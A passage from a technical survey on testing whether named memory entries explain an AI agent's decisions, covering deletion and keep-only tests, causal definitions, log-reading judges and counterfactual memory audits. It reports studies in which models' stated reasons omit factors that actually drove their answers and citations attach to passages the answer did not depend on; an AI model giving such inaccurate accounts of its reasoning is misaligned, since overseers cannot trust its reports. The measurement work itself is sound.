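Most of these methods can still be useful if the tester changes the score v(S) from answer quality to the probability that the agent makes the recorded decision with memory S. Shapley values then describe contributions to that decision, and the tester doesn't need a correct answer. They still don't identify a sufficient subset, so the tester would use them to choose the order in which to try deletions.

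### When the search has already used the test

Backward deletion and JointCore accept a deletion only if the remaining entries pass the keep-only test. Their final subset therefore passes by construction, and citing that pass as evidence for the explanation would be circular. The search does show how small a sufficient subset can be and which deletions failed.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, argue that if comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap measure the quality of an explanation, it is reasonable to search directly for the explanation with the best scores. They did this for a film review classifier using beam search, which builds a ranking of the words one at a time and keeps only the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. The search achieved a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency gap of 0.020, against 0.682 and 0.033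 for LIME, the best existing method they tried.

The search might exploit quirks of the tests or the model. Zhou and Shah checked for this using other scores and tasks where the right explanation was known. The explanations did well on average, and there was no strong evidence that they exploited the model. But the main experiments used one classifier and short sentences, and the search optimised both tests across all explanation sizes. A memory search that optimises only the keep-only test has more freedom to find a subset that preserves the decision for the wrong reason, and the low rates of evidential sufficiency in JointCoreBench show that this happens.

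Because replays are noisy, a search that tries many subsets will also find some that pass by luck. A subset that preserves the decision only half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of preserving it in all five of five replays. If the search tries 20 such subsets, the chance that at least one preserves it in all five is about 47%.

To deal with this, the tester runs the chosen subset again with new seeds after the search has finished, and reports only the new results. These *fresh replays* don't help with a deterministic agent, which will repeat its earlier decision.

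In that case, a second removal method is more informative. If the search replaced entries with "UNKNOWN", the tester can delete them or substitute unrelated entries for the final test. A subset that passes only with the original masks may have depended on those masks.

*Paraphrased and neighbouring cases* test whether the decision depends on the facts in the subset or on details of the prompt. For {m1, m2}, the tester could reword both entries or put the same two facts into another customer's ticket, and the agent should still pay the refund. Rewording is the stricter check, because an explanation of one refund doesn't necessarily apply to other customers, whose tickets may contain reasons to refuse.

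The delete-only test is useful because the search did not optimise for it, so the subset could fail. If removing the subset changes the decision, the subset passes. If the decision stays the same, the remaining entries are sufficient without it, and the tester can search them again. In the refund example, if the search returned {m3}, that subset would fail the delete-only test, and a second search would find {m1, m2}.

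These checks take a manageable number of replays. For a memory of 16 entries, a JointCore search with ten evaluations of five replays each takes 50 replays. Running the keep-only and delete-only tests with two removal methods and 20 fresh replays each adds 80, and a new batch with full memory adds another 20, for a total of 150. The report should include the number of replays used in the search and the number of subsets tried.

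## Testing the explanations that agents and tools give

Often the tester already has an explanation to check. It may be the agent's own account, a citation in its reply, the ranking from the retrieval step, or the verdict of a judge that has read the log. These make different claims about memory, so they call for different tests:

| Source of the explanation | What it claims | Test to run first |
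|---|---|---|
| The agent's account: "I paid because a manager approved it" | The entry made a difference to the decision | Delete-only |
| A citation: "This refund is approved [m3]" | The statement came from that entry | Delete-only, scored on the statement |
| Retrieval rank: the top two entries | These entries resemble the query | Keep-only |
| A log-reading judge: "The agent used the approval in m3" | The action used a detail that only this entry supplied | Delete-only, starting before the entry arrived |

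If the agent says that the approval was enough for the refund, its explanation also needs the keep-only test. Retrieval rank is not itself an explanation of the decision, but someone who offers the top-ranked entries as the explanation implies that the agent needed nothing else.

### The agent's own account

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, ran the closest test of self-reports so far, although they tested factors in a model's input rather than memory entries. In one task, the model chose one of 13 financial advisors for each of 100 synthetic clients, described by 18 fields such as age, financial goals and investible assets. In the other, it rated the risk of 100 synthetic prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, such as profanity or an attempt to get round the model's safety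 rules. The model gave its decision and ranked the three factors that it said had influenced it most.

They then gave each factor two scores, with three trials for each:

necessity score = share of trials in which changing only this factor changed the decision

sufficiency score = share of trials in which the decision stayed the same with this factor kept and the other changeable factors removed

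Any different advisor counted as a change, and so did a shift of even one point in the risk rating. To change a client field, the researchers replaced its value with a very different valid one. To keep only one field, they set the other 17 to "UNKNOWN". In the prompts, they deleted the risky passages. They always left the list of advisors and the ordinary request in place.

The eight model configurations were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, so GPT-5.4 makes up half of every average below.

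| Task and score | Mean correlation with the stated order | Range across configurations | Responses where an uncited factor beat the weakest cited one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor choice, necessity | 0.349 | 0.153 to 0.571 | 57.6% |
| Advisor choice, sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.169 to 0.515 | 58.1% |
| Prompt risk, necessity | 0.431 | 0.014 to 0.711 | 25.8% |
| Prompt risk, sufficiency | 0.580 | 0.354 to 0.755 | 8.9% |

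A correlation of 1 means that the stated order matches the measured one, and random orders would average 0. The models' rankings were therefore informative but often wrong, even though the prompt included instructions to consider whether the outcome would change if a factor were different and whether that factor alone would determine it.

The last column makes the self-reports for advisor choice look worse than they are. It compares the weakest of three cited factors with the strongest of about 15 uncited ones, and each score comes from only three trials. If all 18 factors changed the decision half the time and the trials were independent, the strongest uncited factor would still score higher than the weakest cited one in about 98% of comparisons. By contrast, the prompts had at most four risky passages, so there was usually no more than one uncited passage to compare. The average scores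 are more informative. For advisor choice, the mean necessity score was 0.584 for the three cited factors and 0.561 for the three strongest uncited ones. The cited factors mattered, but others that the models left out mattered about as much.

In the risk task, the models most often cited attempts to get round safety rules, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice influenced the rating more. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the models may emphasise categories that seem more critical.

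More reasoning improved the choice of factors. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score in 76% of advisor responses. The share fell to 60%, 48% and 40% at low, medium and high effort. In the risk task, it fell from 25% to 12%, 9% and 3%. The order of the cited factors improved less steadily. For advisor choice, its correlation with necessity was 0.194 with reasoning off, 0.428 at low effort, 0.452 at medium and 0.353 at high.

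Pawar and colleagues also compared two removal methods on the client profiles, using Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. With contrast substitution, which inserts a very different valid value, the necessity scores of the first, second and third cited factors averaged 0.615, 0.438 and 0.322. With blank removal, which inserts "UNKNOWN", they averaged 0.531, 0.335 and 0.254. Average scores fell from the first cited factor to the third under both methods, but were higher with contrast substitution.

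A third method replaced passages with text that kept most of the original meaning. In the risk task, replacing a passage with another expression of the same kind of risk still changed the rating in about 31% of trials, whether the model had cited that passage first, second or third. Part of the measured necessity could therefore come from the wording of a passage or from noise in the ratings. Pawar and colleagues don't report how often a model changed its decision when the input stayed the same, which would help separate the effect of wording from noise.

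#### Adapting the design to memory entries

To apply this design to memory, the tester can ask the agent to name entries by their labels, then run it with each retrieved entry deleted in turn and with each as the only entry kept. The instructions and the customer's message stay in place, as the list of advisors did. Fixed labels make the answers much easier to compare. When the models could name factors in their own words, 93% of the positions in their advisor explanations changed on a repeat query, compared with 24% with fixed names.

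The biggest change is to test the cited entries together. Pawar and colleagues scored each factor separately and compared sets by averaging those scores, so their method would miss entries that back each other up. In the refund case, all six entries would have a necessity score of 0, and only m3 would have a sufficiency score of 1. If the agent listed m3, m1 and m2 in that order, the correlation with sufficiency would be 0.87, but listing the same entries as m1, m2 and m3 would change it to −0.87. The tester should run both tests on the whole list first, and score the order only if the agent claims the order means something.

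Other parts of the design also need to change:

- The agent should be free to name any number of entries, including none. Pawar and colleagues required exactly three factors, so even a decision that depended on one factor produced two more names.
- Contrast substitution needs a list of valid alternatives. A field such as age has one, but a note about a manager's approval usually doesn't. Deletion and unrelated entries are easier to apply consistently.
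- The request for an explanation should come after the decision. In the original design it was part of the prompt that produced the decision, and it might have affected the choice. A tester can save the agent's state, let it decide, and then ask for the explanation in a separate copy.
- A claim about one refund needs more than three trials.

#### Influences that models leave out

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used a version of the delete-only test to check whether models report that outside information changed their answers. They asked short factual questions, each with a suggested answer, then asked each question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was supplied, but in at most one of the four trials without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model didn't adopt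 the suggested answer, or gave the same answer in at least three of the trials without it. They left the remaining cases unscored.

The models had to end each answer with a line naming the information they had relied on, or "none". For user suggestions, eleven frontier models had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.66, where 0.50 is chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a model names a suggestion that influenced its answer and how often it leaves out one that did not.

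Nine of the eleven models named an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini named 71% of influential suggestions, but also 65% of non-influential ones, so its reports were nearly useless for telling the two apart. An agent's failure to mention an entry is therefore poor evidence that the entry had no influence, so testers should include uncited entries.

The accuracy of an agent's account can also depend on whether the account appears in its reasoning or its final answer. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning. Balanced accuracy was 0.74 for the reasoning but 0.50 for the final answer. A tester should therefore record both and test them separately.

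Training the final line directly, with labels from the deletion test, raised the same model's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. The improvement barely extended to notes in the system prompt, where the score rose from 0.62 to 0.63. This especially matters for agents because some memory systems put retrieved entries there. Three trained models scored between 0.75 and 0.79 when the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information. Zhou and colleagues still treat rerunning the model without each piece as the reference standard, and they advise using it alongside the model's own statements when the stakes are high.

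### Source citations

A cited document can support an answer that didn't come from it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines citation faithfulness as a causal dependence of the answer on the cited document. If a model already has the answer and then finds a document that agrees with it, the citation may be correct but is not faithful. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the faithfulness of such citations a critical but unverified assumption. Anyone can check whether an entry supports a statement by reading it, but testing whether the statement depended on the entry requires deleting the entry.

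Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested citations by planting text. A model answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited one for each sentence of its answer. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four consecutive words from one sentence into a passage the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

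With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the citation moved in 9.1% to 14.8% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better overall. Khan and Bhuyan could only have detected a difference of at least about seven percentage points, so they may have missed a smaller improvement.

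They also ran the model without the planted words. This comparison mattered most when they planted words in a passage that the model already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words and in 100% of cases without them, so the planting does not explain the high rate.

Planting shows that a few matching words can attract a citation, but not which passage the answer depended on. The model could have learned the answer from the Ledger article both times and chosen the wrong label the second time. To find out, a tester would delete the article and check whether the answer changed. For an agent's memory, the tester should score the cited statement separately from the decision, because deleting m3 could change what the agent writes without changing the refund.

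### Retrieval rank

If the refund agent's query is the customer's complaint about a late parcel, m6 may well rank first because it records the delay, but it fails both tests.

*MemCredit* (2026) compared the relevance of memory items with their effect on the decisions of web-browsing agents, which it measured by removing one item at a time. The rank correlation was −0.011 (95% interval −0.073 to 0.077). Removing an item made no measured difference in 86.9% of cases, though other items may have served the same purpose in some of them. The overall correlation combines a group of 11 tasks, where it was −0.191, with a group of 44, where it was 0.135, so relevance may be slightly informative in some settings.

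*Bridge Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern for documents in multi-step searches. A retrieval system can be built to optimise a document's static utility, but across 23,322 observations, static utility was almost unrelated to the document's causal utility for the agent. Every rank correlation was within 0.031 of zero.

Similarity is also a poor guide to which of two conflicting entries is current. Behnam and Wang tested five retrieval models on pairs of contradictory facts, and the models ranked the current fact above the outdated one in 45.7% to 55.7% of pairs, which is close to chance. If the store held both the old and new refund rules, the top-ranked rule could easily be the one the agent ignored.

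Retrieval rank is therefore most useful as a baseline for the entries that an agent names as its reasons.

### Reading the log

#### Tracing values into tool calls

The simplest way to find memory use in a log is to look for a remembered value in the agent's actions. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) does this with MERIT, a benchmark of customer support, IT and personal assistant tasks. Each test task depends on a fact from an earlier session, such as an agreed refund amount. An automatic check confirms that the fact doesn't appear in the current task and that the agent can't get it through its tools. In the main pilot, the agent never succeeded at these tasks without memory, so a matching value in a tool call is good evidence that the agent used its memory.

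In the hardest tasks, the fact had changed between sessions and the agent needed the latest version. With similarity-based retrieval, GPT-4.1-mini had the right value in its prompt in 55 tasks but acted on it in only 30. Mishra and Mishra call the share of tasks where it failed to act on the value, here 45%, the Ignore Rate. In their logs, the old and new values often appeared together, and the agent sometimes averaged them, asked the user, or chose the old one.

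One human annotator checked 100 cases without seeing the program's results and agreed with the program on 93. In the other seven, the annotator thought the agent had used the value and the program had missed this, usually because the agent had reformatted the value. The true Ignore Rate may therefore be a little lower than the measured rate.

Tracing works for a value the agent copies, such as 40 euros, but nothing in m1 and m2 has to appear in the refund call. Tracing can also miss memory that stops an agent from acting. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.8 quoted the remembered refund amounts and then declined to pay, because the records of the change led back only to its own earlier confirmations. The program would count that memory as unused, although the agent's doubts about it explain the decision.

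#### Judging the whole run

MemUse, the method in *Delivered, Not Used*, uses a language model to read the whole recorded run, so it can consider more than copied values. It needs no replays and separates four questions that a simple success rate combines:

- **Delivery:** which text from memory reached the model, and at which step?
- **Novelty:** was the content new, did it settle something the agent had been wondering about, or had the agent already established it?
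- **Influence:** did the agent act on the entry, use it only to open a fuller version, merely mention it, or show no sign of using it?
- **Effect:** if the agent acted on the entry, did that help, do harm or make no difference by the end of the run?

The judge also rates relevance and accuracy, and can leave novelty, influence and effect undetermined. The method groups identical deliveries while an earlier copy is still visible, to avoid counting the same text repeatedly.

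The 8,000 runs covered 500 software-repair tasks, with four configurations of three memory systems and four runs of each. The agents solved 72.7% to 73.4% of the tasks with memory and 73.0% without it. The judge's ratings may explain why the difference was small. Depending on the system, an average of 71.5% to 98.6% of the entries in a delivery were irrelevant, and 51% to 80% of the relevant entries went unused.

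Of the 714 entries that the agents acted on, 421 helped, 16 did harm, 64 made no difference, and 213 had an undetermined effect. About half of these entries first influenced an action after the step at which they arrived. Of the runs with beneficial use, 23.2% still failed, and 68% were on tasks that the agent had solved in all four runs without memory, so the help was often unnecessary.

These figures are only as reliable as the judge, and the paper states that it did not measure agreement with human judgements. The paper's automatic checks confirm that the judge opened the evidence it needed, but not that it interpreted the evidence correctly. The checks sent back 949 of 15,271 judgements for revision, often because the judge had reported little or no use of an entry before reading all the relevant steps. Of the 809 rejected answers that a program could read, only 17 changed any rating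 on revision. The judge also saw the correct solution to each task, which most people reviewing an agent's log would not have.

### Logs and replays together

*Delivered, Not Used* gives an example in which the answer depends on what the agent was already planning. A memory entry arrives at step 6 and advises the agent to add a delay between retries of a function. At step 7, the agent adds one without mentioning the entry. The judge's verdict depends on what the agent did at step 4:

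| At step 4, the agent had | Verdict from the log | What a replay from before step 6 without the entry can add |
|---|---|---|
| Planned to add the delay | No influence | Confirmation that the agent carries out its plan anyway |
| Asked whether the retries need a delay | Undetermined | An estimate of how often it adds the delay unprompted |
| Only printed the code | Acted on the entry | A check on whether it would have worked out the delay itself |

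The judge credits the entry in the last case even if a capable agent could have worked out the answer, but a delete-only test would count against the entry if the agent usually adds the delay anyway. In the first case, the keep-only test can't show that the entry was enough if the agent's plan stays in the prompt, because the agent will then make the same decision with almost any memory.

Replays can also reveal influence that leaves no trace in the log. If the refund agent calls the payment tool without writing a reason, a judge has no basis for crediting m1, m2 or m3. In the software study, 71 runs with memory solved a task that all four runs without memory had failed, but in 64 of them the judge found no memory entry that the agent had acted on. Most of these gains could be chance, since runs without memory also differed from each other by about 18 tasks in each direction. But the method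 defines "no influence" as a lack of evidence for influence, so the logs can't rule out an unrecorded effect.

Logs record what happened in the original run, including delayed effects and mistakes that the agent later corrected, and they remain usable when the model or environment is no longer available. They can also provide evidence of which of two redundant entries the agent relied on, if the agent quoted a detail that appears in only one of them.

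Starting with the log also takes less computation. The judge rated 172,194 entries using 77,329 model calls. Deleting each entry separately and replaying the decision 20 times would take about 3.4 million replays, not counting controls.

For a single important decision, the tester can use the log to identify what the agent received, find any earlier plan, and choose where the replay should start. The tester can then use replays to test the entries that the agent named or cited, or that the judge named. If the judge credits an entry but deleting it doesn't change the decision, the tester should next delete it together with any entries that could replace it. If the judge finds no influence but deleting the entry changes the decision, the tester should repeat the test, replacing the entry with an unrelated one instead of deleting it.

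Replaying a random sample from a large collection of runs can show how much the judge misses. The sample should include entries the judge rated as having no influence, because testing only the credited ones can't reveal influential entries it missed. If deleting each of 100 such entries, along with its copies, never changes the decision beyond normal noise, probably fewer than 3% of the entries rated this way have a detectable effect.

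## What the scores establish about faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a map of important inputs as a claim about the model, and erasing those inputs as a stress test of that claim. An explanation that names memory entries is also a claim, but it can mean different things. "The agent paid because a manager approved" might mean only that the agent would have refused without the approval, or it might mean that the agent took the approval as permission and paid for that reason. The table lists six possible claims, roughly from weakest to strongest.

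| Claim | Test that supports it | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| The decision depended on these entries, given the rest of memory | Delete-only | A second removal method |
| These entries can produce the decision by themselves | Keep-only | A replay with no memory |
| These entries produced the decision in the actual run | Neither is enough | The log, or a replay that blocks the unused route |
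| The agent used their content as the reason it should | Neither is enough | Memories that call for different decisions |
| The same entries would matter in similar cases | Neither is enough | Both tests on a sample of similar cases |
| The explanation describes the computation inside the model | Neither | Interventions on the model's internals |

### The decision depended on these entries

If deleting a set of memory entries changes an agent's decision, that is almost the same as saying the decision depended on those entries, but the result can still mislead. Some self-evolving agents did as well with filler text as with their stored lessons, so a deletion may change a decision only because text is missing, rather than because of what the entries said. Replacing the entries with unrelated ones tests for this.

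Whether the refund depends on m3 also depends on the rest of memory. If someone had filed a second approval before the agent decided, the refund would not have depended on m3. A report should therefore list the entries that stayed in memory during the test.

### These entries can produce the decision

The keep-only test supports this claim unless the agent would have made the same decision with no memory, for example because its instructions require a refund for any order under 10 euros.

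If the agent refuses the refund with an empty memory and pays it with only the offered subset, those entries can produce the refund. But the agent made its original decision with its full memory, where those entries may have had no effect.

### These entries produced the decision in the actual run

Add a new rule to the refund agent's memory:

- m9: from Monday, every refund needs a manager's approval

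The agent follows the new rule, m9, and pays the refund because of m3, the manager's approval. Someone instead explains the refund by {m1, m2}, the premium status and the outdated rule that premium refunds need no approval. This explanation is wrong, because the old rule had no effect in the actual run. The subset still passes the keep-only test, because leaving out m9 puts the old rule back in force. The delete-only test reveals the mistake, since the agent still pays without m1 and m2.

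The two tests can fail to distinguish a cause from an unused backup. Suppose again that m9 is absent, and that the agent first looks for a manager's approval. If it finds one, it pays the refund; otherwise, it checks the customer's status. In the actual run, it found m3 and paid. If the tester deletes m3, the agent checks the status and pays anyway. So {m3} and {m1, m2} both pass the keep-only test and fail the delete-only test, although only m3 produced the refund.

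The literature on causation calls this *preemption*. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes it as a case where two routes might each have been sufficient, but one operates and prevents the other from operating. In overdetermination, both operate.

#### Holding the backup still

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise, so the but-for test doesn't count Suzy's throw as a cause.

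Under the modified definition, X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. For some set of other variables, if we hold them at the values they actually had and change X, the outcome doesn't happen.
3. No smaller part of X meets these conditions.

To apply this to the bottle, Halpern adds variables for whether each rock hits it. Write ST and BT for the two throws, SH and BH for the two hits, and BS for the bottle shattering:

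SH = ST

BH = BT and not SH

BS = SH or BH

Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, so BH was 0. If we hold BH at 0 and cancel Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. If we cancel Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still hits the bottle whatever else we hold at its actual value, so his throw is not a cause.

For the refund agent, the status check corresponds to Billy's hit, because it didn't happen in the actual run. The tester deletes m3 and blocks the status check. If the agent then doesn't pay, m3 was a cause. Deleting m1 and m2 makes no difference, because the agent pays before it would need them.

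This works if the status check is a separate tool call. If the agent reads all three entries in one prompt and decides in a single model call, the tester has no intermediate step to block. With only the entries as variables, the causes under Halpern's definition are {m1, m3} and {m2, m3}, the smallest sets whose deletion stops the refund. Each of the three entries is then only part of a cause. Halpern gets the same kind of result for a forest fire when a lightning strike and a dropped match would each have been enough to start it. Adding variables that describe how the fire started changes the result, which Halpern considers a strength of the definition.

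#### Why the values must be the actual ones

The original Halpern-Pearl definition let the other variables take values they never had, which led to a wrong verdict. In a counterexample by Hopkins and Pearl, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause of death because it would have mattered if B had shot and C hadn't. Similarly, the outdated refund rule would have mattered only if the new rule and the approval had been absent, and the keep-only test on {m1, m2} creates that situation.

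*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) proposes a modified but-for test, which replaces both the cause and the backups it preempted with actions that do nothing. For the refund, this means deleting m1, m2 and m3 together, and the agent then no longer pays. But the tester must already know which route was the backup, because the replay result would be the same if {m1, m2} were the cause and m3 the backup. The tester may be able to tell from the log, for example if the agent paid before it looked up the customer's status.

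Researchers still disagree about how to define an actual cause. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that a definition is useful. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition violate a reasonable constraint, the "principle of presumption". A tester who says an entry "actually caused" a decision should state which definition they used.

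### The agent used the content as the reason it should

Suppose an agent pays a refund whenever its memory mentions a manager, and m3, which records a manager's approval, is the only entry that mentions one. The subset {m3} passes both tests, but the agent would also have paid if the manager had refused the refund, so it would be misleading to say that it paid because of the approval.

To detect this, a tester can give the agent memories that call for different decisions and check whether each decision follows. Zhang and colleagues developed the Counterfactual Memory Audit to do this for the robot controllers mentioned earlier. They create two histories that the robot could really have had, which end in the same scene but call for different actions. In a task called Put Back, for example, the robot has picked up a block and must return it to its original tray. Both possible trays are now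 empty, so the robot can identify the right one only from memory.

The controller receives the same images, instruction, joint positions and random seed with each memory. Zhang and colleagues save both actions before scoring them and select pairs of histories without looking at the outcomes.

#### Four measures

Let A₀ and A₁ be the actions that the controller takes with the two memories. The audit asks four questions:

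- **Sensitivity:** how far apart are A₀ and A₁ as motor commands?
- **Choice:** does each action head for the tray that its own history calls for?
- **Physical value:** does the matching memory move the block further toward the right tray than the other memory does?
- **Reliability:** do both memories lead to the right tray under every random seed?

For choice, Yw(A) is +1 if action A selects the right tray for history w, −1 if it selects the other tray, and 0 if the choice is unclear. For physical value, Vw(A) is the progress toward the right tray. Averaged over pairs and seeds, the two scores are:

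F = ½[Y₀(A₀) + Y₁(A₁)]

U = ½[V₀(A₀) − V₀(A₁) + V₁(A₁) − V₁(A₀)]

The table gives the results for a controller called Mem-0. "Later Swap" is the two-block task described earlier, in which swapping the histories never changed the chosen tray.

| Measure | Put Back | Later Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose action changed | 64 of 64 | 24 of 24 |
| Mean distance between actions | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Right tray chosen | 72.9% | 50% |
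| Choice score, F | 0.529 | 0 |
| Physical value, U | 0.185 | −0.019 |
| Fully reliable pairs | 20 of 64 | 0 of 24 |

Changing the memory altered the motor commands by about the same amount in both tasks. The 50% for later Swap is guaranteed, because the tray the robot chose is right for one history in each pair.

In Put Back, the robot chose correctly on average but often failed on individual pairs. It was right only 11.5% of the time for one of the four target trays, compared with 86.5% to 97.9% for the others. Ordinary success rates did not reveal these problems, because the same controller had completed 20 of 20 Put Back episodes and 19 of 20 Swap episodes before the audit.

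#### Controls

The robot might have been reacting to irrelevant differences between the histories, such as the route it had taken. In 48 further Put Back pairs, Zhang and colleagues made two versions of each history, with different detours. The robot chose the right tray 75.3% of the time with one detour and 75.7% with the other. The effect of the detour stayed within the ten-percentage-point limit they had set in advance. This rules out a large effect only for those two detours.

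They also ran the audit on cases with known answers. A controller designed to follow the history scored F = 1 on 48 pairs. Scoring the same action under both memories gave F = U = 0, as it must. In 96 ordinary episodes, an automatic detector found the relevant kind of decision in 86, and labelled 52 correct, 22 unclear and 12 wrong. Such decisions therefore occur in normal use, although the researchers couldn't reproduce the exact later Swap pairs there.

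Memory could still have a strong effect over a longer run. In ordinary Put Back episodes, Zhang and colleagues replaced the robot's history with one that called for the opposite tray. Two controllers each went for that tray in all 48 runs and never completed the task. At an early point, Mem-0's immediate actions were all unclear, but in every run it later went for the tray in memory. An unclear first action therefore doesn't show that the agent ignored its memory.

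Another experiment restored one component of a wiped memory, but the result doesn't show that the component is sufficient by itself. Mem-0 completed 26 of 36 Swap episodes without a wipe and 6 after one. Restoring the 4,096-byte component raised the count to 20, and so did rebuilding the entire memory. The rest of the memory had already refilled from new observations, so both repairs produced identical memories.

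#### Physical trials

Zhang and colleagues retrained Mem-0 for a real two-armed robot and tested it on Put Back and Repick, where the robot must select the object its history indicates. Each task had eight pairs of histories and 32 runs.

| Result | Put Back | Repick |
|---|---|---|
| Right target | 6 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| Wrong target | 6 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| No clear selection | 19 of 32 | 17 of 32 |
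| Manipulation completed | 9 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Completed at the wrong target | 5 of 9 | 5 of 10 |
| Pairs correct in all four runs | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

In 16 Put Back comparisons with matched seeds, swapping the memory moved the robot toward the newly remembered tray three times and the opposite way three times. Nine showed no change. Changing the random seed altered the joint positions about nine times as much as swapping the memory. The robot's operators labelled the outcomes themselves, and the robot didn't always move in the same direction when identical commands were repeated, so the exact counts are uncertain. Still, on this hardware the controller clearly didn't use its memory dependably.

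For a text agent, the audit could start with a memory where the refund should depend on m3 and use two copies of the retrieved set that differ only in whether m3 records an approval or a refusal. Under every seed, the agent should pay the refund when m3 records an approval and decline it when m3 records a refusal. Rewording both versions of m3 without changing their meaning would control for irrelevant differences.

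### Right decisions on inadequate evidence

Neither the sufficiency gap nor comprehensiveness takes the task's rule into account, so a subset can pass both tests by reproducing a mistake, such as a refund based on an outdated rule.

Correct answers can also lack adequate evidence. In JointCoreBench, many subsets that preserved a model's decision had lost the evidence for it, and the same problem occurs in ordinary memory retrieval. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* used a language model that saw the correct answers to judge whether retrieved sets contained enough evidence. With the memory system Mem0, 59.0% of answers to 200 questions about long conversations were correct, but only 45.5% of the retrieved sets were sufficient. Unless the judge made mistakes, at least 27 correct answers therefore came from insufficient sets.

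The gap was larger on a second benchmark, LongMemEval-S, where 72.4% of answers were correct and 48.0% of sets were sufficient. However, the sufficiency figures for that benchmark are all whole percentages, which suggests that they come from a smaller sample than the 500 questions used for accuracy.

Conversely, sufficient evidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* gave three models all the relevant evidence for questions in which one change affects other facts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82.3% correctly, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 39.6% and GPT-4o-mini 1.8%. A tester who judged the evidence by GPT-4o-mini's answers would wrongly conclude it was insufficient.

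### The same entries would matter in similar cases

An explanation that holds for one customer's refund may fail for the next customer's. The same problem appears in the Put Back results, where a tester who tried only the three easier trays would have wrongly expected the robot to do well on the fourth.

Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests assume a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs exactly when its reasoning is similar. They consider this assumption more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because one clear exception is enough to disprove faithfulness, while a proof would require checking a very large number of inputs.

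A tester can still estimate how often an explanation holds in similar cases. The tester defines which cases count as similar, such as last month's premium customers with late parcels, then draws a random sample and runs both tests on the corresponding entries in each case. If the entries pass both tests in 43 of 50 sampled cases, the 95% interval for the pass rate among all similar cases is about 74% to 93%.

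### When the selection encodes the answer

A method that selects entries to explain many decisions can reveal each decision through its choice of entries instead of their content. In an example from *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024), a method explains diagnoses of pneumonia or a cold by selecting the patient's height whenever pneumonia is likely and hair colour whenever it isn't. Neither fact is medically relevant, but anyone who knows the pattern can predict the diagnosis from which fact the method selected.

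They define encoding as follows. Let y be the outcome, v a set of inputs with values a, and Eᵥ = 1 if the method selected v. The explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

p(y | xᵥ = a, Eᵥ = 1) ≠ p(y | xᵥ = a)

In other words, knowing that the method selected these inputs gives information about the outcome beyond what their values give.

The keep-only test would catch a memory version of the height trick. If a method cited the customer's email preference whenever the agent paid, an agent given only that entry wouldn't pay, because it wouldn't know the code. Encoding is harder to catch when the selected text pushes the model toward the same answer. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) introduced EVAL-X, a score that uses a separate model trained to predict outcomes from random subsets of the input. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) then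 built explanations of film-review classifications from words associated with the predicted label. These ten-word explanations scored 83.7% accuracy on EVAL-X, although the method used nothing from the classifier except its predictions.

#### Hidden control entries

An explanation can also leave out the entry that determines which other entries affect the outcome. Suppose a, b and c are fair coin flips, and the outcome y equals a with probability 0.9 when c = 1 and equals b with probability 0.9 when c = 0. An explanation could select a when c = 1 and b when c = 0 without ever selecting c.

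If we know only that a = 1, the probability that y = 1 is 0.7, the average of 0.9 (when a matters) and 0.5 (when it doesn't). If we also know that the explanation selected a, we can infer that c = 1, even though the explanation doesn't include c, and the probability rises to 0.9.

Tests based on deletion can fail to detect this. ROAR, the retraining test by Hooker and colleagues, and a related score, FRESH, check how well the remaining inputs predict the outcome. When c = 1, removing a leaves b and c, which give no information about y. Puli and colleagues prove that both tests therefore give this explanation the best possible score. They prove that EVAL-X gives its best score only to non-encoding explanations, but it can still rank an encoding explanation above a non-encoding one when both have to be short. Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding. With a large enough penalty,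 it ranks every non-encoding explanation above the encoding ones.

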